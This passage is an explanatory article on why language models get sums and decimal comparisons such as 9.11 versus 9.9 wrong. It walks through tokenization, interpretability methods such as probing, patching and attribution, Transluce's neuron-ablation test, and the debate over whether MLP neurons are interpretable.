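# Arithmetic and number-comparison errors in language models, and the bag-of-heuristics account

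## How a model produces a number and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by taking in a passage and scoring every unit of text that could come next. A program picks one of the high-scoring units, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. This design doesn't include the rules of addition. Models learn arithmetic from their training text, and many handle short sums well, but some of their mistakes look bizarre to anyone who learned to add at school.

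Researchers often study two of these mistakes. The first is in comparing numbers. Models asked to compare 9.11 with 9.9 have answered that 9.11 is larger, which *Number Cookbook* (2024) called surprising in systems that could already solve Olympiad-level problems. The second is in adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made errors at 20 digits. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it usually wrote a short Python script. Newer models have surpassed all of these, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reported the same decline at far shorter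 lengths. Its three training checkpoints scored between 97.7 and 99.6% on two-digit sums and lower on four and six digits.

A person who knows how to carry digits can add 20-digit numbers, though slowly. If a model's accuracy depends on how long the numbers are, it is either using a different method or using the same one unreliably, and researchers can rarely tell which from its answers alone.

### One sum, followed through the network

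When Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, is given the prompt "36+59=", a fixed program called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The four tokens here are 36, +, 59 and =. The network then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The lookup treats 36 as an arbitrary label, so any information in the vector about the size of 36 was learned in training.

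Each token position now has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward block, or MLP. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one next token.

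Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts from the last position, the "=", which starts with no information about 36 or 59, so attention has to bring it there. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little of this transfer Llama 3 8B needs. For almost the first half of the network, they blocked positions from exchanging anything specific to the prompt. They then let the last position read from the others in only two layers, and blocked it from doing so in the remaining layers. Of the problems that the full model got right, the restricted network still solved 99.5% of the sums of three numbers, but only 85.4% of the sums of two.

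Once the operands have arrived, the MLPs do most of the remaining computation. An MLP neuron is one unit in a layer's feed-forward block. It fires on some input pattern and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. With activations $h_n$ and fixed vectors $v_n$, the block's output is $\sum_n h_n v_n$. For example, one neuron might fire when the sum is in the nineties and have a vector that favours the tokens 90 to 99. Another might fire when the operands' last digits add up to a number ending in 5 and have a vector that favours 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Each vector favours ten tokens, but 95 is the only one that both favour.

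The network turns the final vector at "=" into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these logits into probabilities using $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If the logit for 95 is one higher than the logit for 94 and all the others are far lower, 95 gets a probability of about 73%. A slightly low logit for the correct token can therefore be enough to cause a wrong answer, even if most of the calculation worked.

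All of this happens in one forward pass, without any written intermediate steps. A model that writes out steps before answering, which researchers call written reasoning or chain of thought, runs a new forward pass for each token and can use its earlier steps as input.

### What tokenization changes

The prompt above is four tokens long in Llama 3, but not necessarily in other language models. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while the range ends at 361 in GPT-J, an older model, and at 557 in Pythia-6.9B. *IGC* (2025) established by inspecting Llama 3.1's tokenizer that it groups the digits of numbers above 999 in threes from the left. So 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 6789 becomes 678 and 9. If the model has to add those two numbers, the token 123 stands for hundreds and 678 stands for tens, so digits with the same place value don't line up.

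The way a number is split into tokens affects a model's accuracy. When *Tokenization counts* (2024) added commas to numbers to force grouping from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9%. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is a good one because only the input format changed. Tokenization also affects what a network learns. In six-digit addition experiments, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that a model with three-digit tokens developed features (directions in a model's activations that stand for something a person can name) for the remainder after dividing by 2, 5 and 10, while a model that received most six-digit numbers as single tokens developed no such features.

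Gemma 2 splits every number into single digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the important difference from Llama 3 is in the output. Given 347+231=, Llama 3 has to produce the token 578 in one forward pass, while Gemma 2 only has to produce 5 and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes. Consistent with this, the researchers found that as Gemma 2 9B prepared the first digit, it had many neurons that tracked the hundreds column, a group for the tens that soon shrank, and none for the units.

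Writing a number one digit at a time is still difficult because the model must write the leftmost digit first. For 36+59, the tens digits add to 8, but the correct tens digit is 9 because 6+9 carries. The model has to account for the carry before it writes the units digit. People avoid this problem by adding from the right.

Qwen and the early Llama models also use single-digit tokens, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while OpenAI's recent open models use tokens of up to three digits. Researchers have to infer the scheme for closed models. Bie and colleagues found that Anthropic's token counter adds one token per three digits for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google's adds one per digit for Gemini 2.5. A finding about one model family may therefore not apply to another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "bag of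 heuristics" for model arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), acknowledge this limitation in their own result, which comes entirely from models with multi-digit tokens.

Tokenization may also explain the decimal error. Many tokenizers split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), the model compares the last tokens and judges 9.11 to be larger because 11 is greater than 9. This explanation fits the mistake, but it is still a conjecture about how the network processes its tokens. Checking it requires examining activations, the numbers a network computes between prompt and answer.

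### Five diagnostic operations

The least invasive method is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity from a model's activations. For example, they can apply a probe to the vector at "=" after each layer to find the first layer at which it identifies 95. Nikankin and colleagues used a probe that chose among 1,000 possible answers in Llama 3 8B. It succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onward.

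A probe shows that a model's activations contain information, not that the model uses it, and the probe can be much more accurate than the model's own answers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave models pairs of numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Their probe picked the larger number from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 94.8% of the time. The model's own answer was right 55.1% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

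Ablation tests whether a model uses an activation by setting it to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checking what the model loses. For example, a researcher can switch off one neuron and see whether the model still answers 36+59 with 95. The result can overstate or understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. An ablated network may also end up in states it never reaches in normal use, so part of the damage can come from the method. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when the main one fails, and in one case these compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

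Activation patching is a more targeted method that replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, to test whether that activation causes the answer. Baeumel and colleagues ran 347+231, which gives 578, and copied in the activations of neurons tied to the units digit from a run on 261+512, which gives 773. The output became 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first. Across their test pairs for addition in Llama 3 8B, patching these neurons produced exactly the intended combination of digits 51% of the time. The neurons clearly influence the units digit, but they do not control it completely.

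Copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a result needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone destroys the result. If either one is enough, restoring A alone recovers the result and breaking A alone does nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that every single part can flip a decision under patching while no single ablation does. This is a problem for any theory of many small overlapping contributions, since each one may look decisive in one experiment and unnecessary in another.

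Patching also cannot show how the model handles what the two prompts share, such as the plus sign when 36+59 is swapped for 36+52. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of the method that a patch can also work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, though researchers disagree about how common this is.

Patching every neuron in a large model one by one takes too long, so researchers often use attribution, which estimates how much each internal unit contributed to a given output, such as the logit of 95, for all neurons at once. A common version, attribution patching, multiplies the change in an activation, $\delta$, by the gradient of the output score $M$ with respect to that activation. This treats the score as a linear function of the activation, so the estimate can be wrong when the true function curves. For example, if the score were the square of the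 activation, moving the activation from 1 to 2 would raise the score by 3, but the gradient at 1 would predict a rise of 2.

The missing 1 is the second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ measures how the gradient changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in real models to this term and found that it comes from the layers after the unit in question. The unit's own curvature was almost uncorrelated with the error. Attribution is thus a good way to find candidate units, which patching can then check.

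A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that performs one task. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the proposed circuit is left working. Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit by setting it to its average, then measured the logit of the correct answer as a fraction of the highest logit. If that fraction is 1 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 0.9 with the circuit intact, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.875. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 0.96.

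Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness differently, as the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gets right, so the two groups' figures are not comparable. Even under one definition, the score depends on the ablation method, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports a median well over 100% for one setting. A high score also does not single out one explanation, because two different circuits may score equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness.

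A more serious problem for studying mistakes is that a circuit can match a model's correct answers without reproducing its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The circuits matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its share of reproduced errors from 14.2 to 75.1%, with almost no loss elsewhere, so the original circuit had left out parts of the network that caused the errors. The 0.96 for arithmetic comes from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it is of little use in explaining why a sum goes wrong.

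### Memorisation, heuristic and algorithm

What these tools turn up still needs a description, and the dispute over model arithmetic is largely about which of three words fits.

Memorisation is storing the answers to particular problems, as when a model reproduces 95 for 36+59 because that sum occurred in its training text. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input in its range, as column addition does. A heuristic is a rule that applies to some inputs and makes some answers more likely without determining the answer alone, like the two imagined neurons, one for sums in the nineties and one for sums ending in 5. A bag of heuristics is an unordered set of such rules whose effects add up to determine the answer.

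Memorization, a bag of heuristics and an algorithm differ first in how they should handle unseen problems. Training text could plausibly contain all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model that gets random sums of that length right cannot be looking up whole answers. A bag of heuristics should extend to new problems wherever enough of its rules apply, and be inconsistent elsewhere. An algorithm should work throughout its range, but a network with a fixed number of layers can only take so many steps in one pass, so a procedure that fails beyond some length may still be an algorithm below it.

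Errors are harder to interpret, because different mechanisms can produce the same one. A failed lookup of a stored answer could return almost any number, whether or not it resembles the correct one. Heuristics should produce answers that are partly right, such as 94 for 36 + 59, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. A faulty algorithm should produce errors that reflect the step that failed, so dropping the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85. But a bag of heuristics would also give 85 if its rules for the tens digit were weak. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. This is evidence against stored answers, but it does little to distinguish heuristics from a faulty algorithm.

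Error rates over many problems can be more informative, because a fixed procedure with a small chance of error at each step should become less accurate smoothly as the number of steps grows. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested Gemini Pro this way. The model's accuracy was erratic when it was simply asked to add, but fell smoothly with the length of the numbers when the prompt specified a digit-by-digit procedure. This suggests that, without those instructions, the model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths.

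Researchers can also remove a few neurons and see which problems the model gets wrong. If the model has memorised its sums, it should fail on some particular sums and still get neighbouring ones right. If it uses heuristics, removing one should weaken support for the answer on every problem that heuristic covers, but often without changing the answer, since other heuristics still favour it. If it uses an algorithm, removing a step should break every problem that needs that step. Without carrying, for example, the model should fail on 36+59 and 28+47 but not on 31+42. Backup components make this test less conclusive too, because an algorithm with a spare copy of a step would still work after losing the original.

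Nikankin and colleagues looked inside GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B to see how they add, and reported a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in the same two models and reported an algorithm. Both descriptions may be right, since Baeumel and colleagues suggest that neurons that look like heuristics could be parts of digit-by-digit circuits. Researchers also disagree about whether the distinction holds at all.

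## Why Llama 3.1 said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

The decimal error became widely known in July 2024, after a vote on the Chinese television show *Singer 2024*. Sun Nan received 13.8% of the online votes and the American singer Chanté Moore received 13.11%. Some viewers joked that Moore had the larger share, and one suggested asking an AI. Chen's *Maths test stumps AI models* reported mixed results. The chatbots Kimi and Baixiaoying answered wrongly at first and corrected themselves when the user led them through the problem step by step. Alibaba's Qwen ran Python code, and ByteDance's Doubao got the answer right with an example about money.

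The question spread further when Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, posted about it on X, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) listed GPT-4o, Kimi and Doubao among the models that compared 9.11 and 9.9 incorrectly, so Doubao's answers evidently varied. GPT-4o was inconsistent too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, one user reported a correct answer on 20 August, while others still got the wrong one.

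Some small open models still made the mistake a year later, even when they reasoned in writing. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared the whole-number parts of 9.11 and 9.8, found them equal, and then chose 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model trained to reason, compared 8.11 with 8.9 correctly after rewriting 8.9 as 8.90. These are single examples, but they suggest that written steps help only if they include writing both numbers to the same decimal place.

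The evidence on the larger models of 2026 concerns decimals in general. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* measured the longest numbers each model could handle with at least 90% accuracy. On decimal comparison, that length was much greater for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. The survey still lists 9.11 > 9.9 as an error of leading models, but that pair is now a poor test because newer models may have seen the question and its answer in training.

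### How Monitor works

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released a tool called Monitor in October 2024 and used it to investigate this error in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Monitor shows which neurons contributed to part of the model's answer and lets the user switch some of them off.

Neurons come without labels, so Transluce first had to describe them. The model has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. That is too many to describe by hand, so the researchers used other language models (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). They ran Llama on a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages and recorded the passages on which each neuron fired most strongly. An explainer model read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator model then used each description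 to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at every token of some new passages. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. Each neuron got two descriptions, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations.

For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Describing the whole model cost about $21,000. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's 0.55. A correlation of 0.61 means that a description accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The simulator had been trained on similar machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had not been, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

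Once the descriptions exist, Monitor estimates which neurons mattered for a chosen token $t$ in the answer. For neuron $n$ with activation $h_n$, the attribution is

$$A_n = h_n \, \frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial h_n}$$

The gradient measures how quickly the token's log-probability changes as the neuron's activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much log-probability the token would lose if the activation were set to zero. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 has an attribution of 0.2, so setting its activation to zero should multiply the token's probability by about $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, so it too is an approximation.

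Many neurons can have a high attribution for the same token, so Monitor includes an AI system, which Transluce calls a linter, that groups neurons with related descriptions into clusters. Users then see a few active concepts instead of a long list of neurons. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the linter sometimes fails to produce informative clusters.

The user can then type a phrase, such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds the 500 neurons whose descriptions best match the phrase, about 0.1% of the total, and switches them off. Bible verses are a suspected cause because chapter 9, verse 11 comes after chapter 9, verse 8. If neurons for verses are active when the model reads 9.8 and 9.11, they might lead it to treat 9.11 as later and therefore larger.

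### The test on 1,280 comparisons

To test the idea on more than one example, Transluce ran 1,280 queries comparing X.Y with X.Z, where X ranged from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. The unmodified model answered 55% correctly. Accuracy was between 54 and 57% with random neurons switched off, and 76% with the Bible-verse neurons switched off. With a combined set of neurons switched off, Transluce reported 79% in its table and 77% in its text.

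The improvement is too large to be chance. If the queries were independent, the standard error on the 55% would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the gain was 21 points. The discrepancy between 79 and 77% doesn't affect the conclusion. Switching off random neurons didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from switching off just any part of the network. This is a fairly weak control, however, because most random neurons probably do little on a question about decimals. A stronger control would switch off 500 other neurons that are as active on these questions as the Bible-verse ones.

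When Z had only one digit, as in 9.8 and 9.6, the untouched model scored 100%. So Llama 3.1 could compare tenths, but it made errors when one number had more decimal places than the other. Even then, it did not consistently follow the Bible's order. It scored 55%, so it chose the right and wrong numbers almost equally often. A model that always treated the digits after the point as a verse number would have scored 0%, because Z is greater than Y as a whole number in every one of those queries.

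The ranges in Transluce's queries allow 320 pairs, and the number with one decimal digit is larger in all of them. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always calling the shorter number larger. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons may have fixed the model's comparison of decimals, or it may only have made the model more likely to call the shorter number larger. Transluce's queries cannot distinguish these explanations, but a pair such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger, could.

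| Rule | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 or 9.6 | 9.8 or 9.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the values | 9.8 (right) | 9.8 (right) | 9.85 (right) |
| Compare the digits after the point as whole numbers | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.8 (right) | 9.85 (right) |
| Choose the number with fewer digits | 9.8 (right) | no preference | 9.8 (wrong) |

A model that reads the numbers as Bible verses correctly ranks 9.85 above 9.8, but only because 85 is greater than 8. The unmodified model should therefore do well on such pairs. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons should preserve that performance if it lets the model compare values, but reduce it if it only makes the model favour shorter numbers. The 100% score on one-digit pairs does not distinguish between these explanations, because a preference for shorter numbers has no effect when both are the same length.

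A small, constant shift towards the shorter number would be enough to produce Transluce's result, with no change in how the model compares decimals. If the gap between the two answers' logits follows a bell curve across queries, a shift of 0.58 standard deviations would raise accuracy from 55% to 76%. If the untouched model got 90% of pairs like 9.8 and 9.85 right, with the same spread, the same shift would lower that to about 76%. The 90% is invented, but a drop of that size would be easy to see if someone ran the control.

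Transluce itself gave several caveats. The model might be distracted by having too many concepts active at once. In that case, removing a group of active neurons could help regardless of what the group was about, and the improvement would have nothing to do with the order of Bible verses. Some of the neurons might also have several meanings, so that the label "Bible verses" leaves out the role that matters here. Finally, the choice of neurons might have overfitted to these queries without improving comparisons in general.

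Transluce also noted some seemingly unrelated neurons for climbing. These may be relevant because American rock-climbing grades run 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, in the same order as Bible verses. If that is why the neurons were active, the underlying concept may be any numbering in which 5.10 comes after 5.9.

### The same question in another format

Llama 3.1 can also get the original question right with all its neurons working. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked the same model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger in three prompt formats. The model was always wrong in a question-and-answer format, wrong 95% of the time in its usual chat format, and always right when the prompt was a plain line ending in "Answer:". Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but set the model to always pick its highest-scoring token. Repeating a prompt should then give the same answer, so the 1,000 runs are not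 much more informative than one.

Sandoval then used activation patching to find where the model processes the formats differently. Copying a whole layer's activations from the plain format into the question-and-answer format produced gibberish. Copying only the output of attention at layer 10 corrected the answer, while doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying attention patterns from the failing format into the plain format made the plain format fail too. Sandoval attributes the error to features for the prompt's format overriding the features for numbers. Some of these format features were about 1.5 times as strong in the failing runs. This fits Transluce's suggestion that other active concepts interfere with the model's answer.

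Some of the details need replication. Each attention layer in this model has 32 heads, which move information in parallel. Sandoval reports that patching any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads fixed the answer and that no combination of odd-numbered heads did. That would be very surprising, because the numbers are only labels and the model's design doesn't distinguish even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones.

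The repair also has little support beyond the original pair. Sandoval tried four others, and the model got three of them right in the failing format without the repair. It got the fourth pair, 10.9 and 10.11, wrong, and the repair did not fix the error. In all five pairs the number with one decimal digit is larger, so this experiment lacks a control that Transluce's also lacked.

### Verses, dates, versions and tokens

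Researchers and commentators have offered four main explanations for the error. The model may be reading the numbers as Bible verses (9:11 comes after 9:8), dates (11 September comes after 8 September) or software versions (9.11 comes after 9.8), or it may be comparing the tokens 11 and 8 as whole numbers. All four predict the error, so choosing between them requires finding cases where their predictions differ or intervening on the network.

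Only the Bible-verse explanation has evidence from switching off the neurons supposedly responsible, and that evidence has the problems described above. The explanation is also slightly odd as a complete one, since most English Bibles separate chapter and verse with a colon, while the question uses a decimal point.

The date explanation is plausible partly because 9.11 is a famous date. If dates are responsible, the model should make fewer mistakes when X is above 12, because a number such as 15.11 cannot be a date with the month first. Transluce's queries could test this, since X ran up to 20. Sandoval's results weakly suggest that 11 is special, because the two failures were on 9.11 and 10.11, while the model got 8.7 and 8.12 right. But 8.12 can be a date too, and five pairs are too few to establish anything.

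*9.9 vs 9.11* (Liang, 2025) argues that the model may have read the numbers as software versions, in which case its answer was correct, because version 9.11 comes after 9.9 and 9.10. TechNode's article offers some support, reporting that ChatGPT and Kimi both gave the right answer after users added "in terms of numerical value". But the same would be expected if the models had read the numbers as dates or verses. A follow-up message also suggests to the model that its first answer was unsatisfactory, and with only two options, changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. A better test would include the phrase in the first message.

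Ambiguity also doesn't explain the written answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model described the task as comparing decimal numbers, which is the intended reading, but its answer still included the faulty step that .11 is greater than .8. What a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The same example is evidence against tokenization, the explanation given in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no token for 11, yet it still compared 11 with 8. Sandoval's experiment is further evidence, because Llama 3.1 received the same numbers in all three formats and answered correctly in one. The survey's evidence for tokenization is that models with different tokenizers fail at different lengths, but those models also differ in many other ways. Having 11 as one token may make the error more likely, but tokenization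 cannot be the whole cause.

These explanations could also be parts of a single one. A model trained on enough verses, dates and version numbers could learn a general rule to treat the digits after a point as a whole number. It would then have both this rule and the one for decimals, and details such as the prompt's format could determine which one decides its answer. This would explain why Llama 3.1 was right about half the time. Related errors occur when models compare numbers across notations and units.

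### What a "Bible neuron" is

Even this broader explanation depends on what the 500 neurons do. Choi and colleagues reported that some neurons with "bible" labels fired on text unrelated to the Bible. Their method could easily miss a neuron's second role, because it describes each neuron mainly from the passages on which it fires most strongly. If a neuron fired strongly on Genesis 9:11 and moderately on section 9.11 of a manual, its description would mention only Genesis. The descriptions also leave out how a neuron's firing affects the answer.

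*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a clear example of the second problem in the same model. One neuron in layer 28 makes the token "John" more likely, whether the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Transluce's description of the neuron does not mention John, so someone choosing neurons by their descriptions would not know that this one affects both answers.

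In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that many researchers had been wrong to stop studying neurons directly. They had assumed that most neurons had several unrelated meanings, usually because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into more readable features. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

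Those numbers are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

The essay also suggests that many neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings developed through small extensions of one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think these meanings were unrelated. A Bible-verse neuron could have developed in the same way, from verses to other texts with numbered chapters and sections. Its label would then be accurate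 but too narrow, and switching it off would weaken a general tendency to treat numbers as section numbers.

Other studies support parts of this view. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann worked on both that paper and Transluce's neuron descriptions.

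The most detailed support comes from Cammarata's own company. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Most of its neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. Neurons had most of their influence when they fired unusually strongly. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. If this held for Llama 3.1, it would matter less that Transluce's descriptions cover only strong activations.

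It may not hold for Llama 3.1, which uses all its neurons on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding the share of neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, which also uses all its neurons, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed per token was about twenty times as high in the largest model as in the smallest. Even the larger models therefore relied on many activations that the Goodfire team could discard in Qwen.

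*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports broader objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures partly measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons whose main job a person can name, and naming that job does not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

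In the 9.11 test, Monitor chose its 500 neurons by description alone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute to the output, and could steer models about as well as trained methods can. Repeating Monitor's test with neurons chosen in both ways, and adding pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, would show whether the Bible-verse neurons carry a mistaken order or only favour longer numbers.

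## How models compare years, notations and units

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), published before the 9.11 question became famous, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small compares numbers. They gave the model, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has only 12 layers, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. A war cannot end before it starts, so the model has to favour numbers above 32.

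### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small did fairly well at completing sentences with a later year. Over 10,000 sentences, the total probability it gave to later years exceeded the total for all other years by an average of 81.7 percentage points. If nearly all its probability went to two-digit numbers, about 91% of it went to later years.

To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another along a chosen route. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years after 32 will instead favour years after 01, including many wrong ones, so patching an important component lowers the score.

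This search picked out the MLPs in the last four layers and several attention heads. The heads bring the start year to the last position, and the MLPs raise the logits of later years. The last MLP mostly favours the 50 years after the start, which is a reasonable limit on how long a war lasts. When this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the network received 01, the score was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, the score fell to −36.6%, so most of the probability went to impossible years. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later used a different method on the same task and found the same layer 10 MLP and layer 9 attention head.

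Few of the 3,072 neurons in the layer-10 MLP mattered much, and none could compute "greater than" alone, because a neuron only scales a fixed vector. A neuron that boosts years above 50 can boost them more for some start years than for others, but it cannot move its cutoff to 32. Several neurons with different cutoffs can together shift the cutoff if they fire for different start years. The summed output of the ten most important neurons was a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons made it sharper. This was close to what was called a bag of heuristics a year later.

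GPT-2 also used the circuit on prompts where it produced the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but it used the same circuit and predicted later ones. It made the same mistake with years BC. The circuit would have worked for the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17", but there GPT-2 relied on other components and repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues described the mechanism as somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

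Goodfire returned to the task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The company trained a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses more readable features. It then used the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

Some of the features it found resembled general rules. One promoted years above 12, and especially above 60, for nearly any start year. Others were very narrow, such as one that had an effect only for start years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11. Some features had no obvious connection to the task. One favoured even numbers after an odd start year, and in ordinary text it fired on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Another promoted low years after a low start year, which often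 works against the right answer.

Goodfire noted that the narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons in the original study did. The method may partly explain this, since choosing features on a single prompt with the year 1711 favours features specific to 11. The feature that affected predictions only for 11 also fired before many other numbers below 30 in ordinary text, so its role is probably broader than the test on years suggests.

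### Numbers as values and as strings

A year in a sentence about a war is a quantity, but the same digits can also be a label, as in a phone number or product code, where only the digits and their order matter. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish these two uses. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

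The researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Numerical distance is one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, with a tiny correction for zero. String distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For example, 200 is very close to 199 in value but differs from it in all three digits, and it is twice 100 but differs from it in only one.

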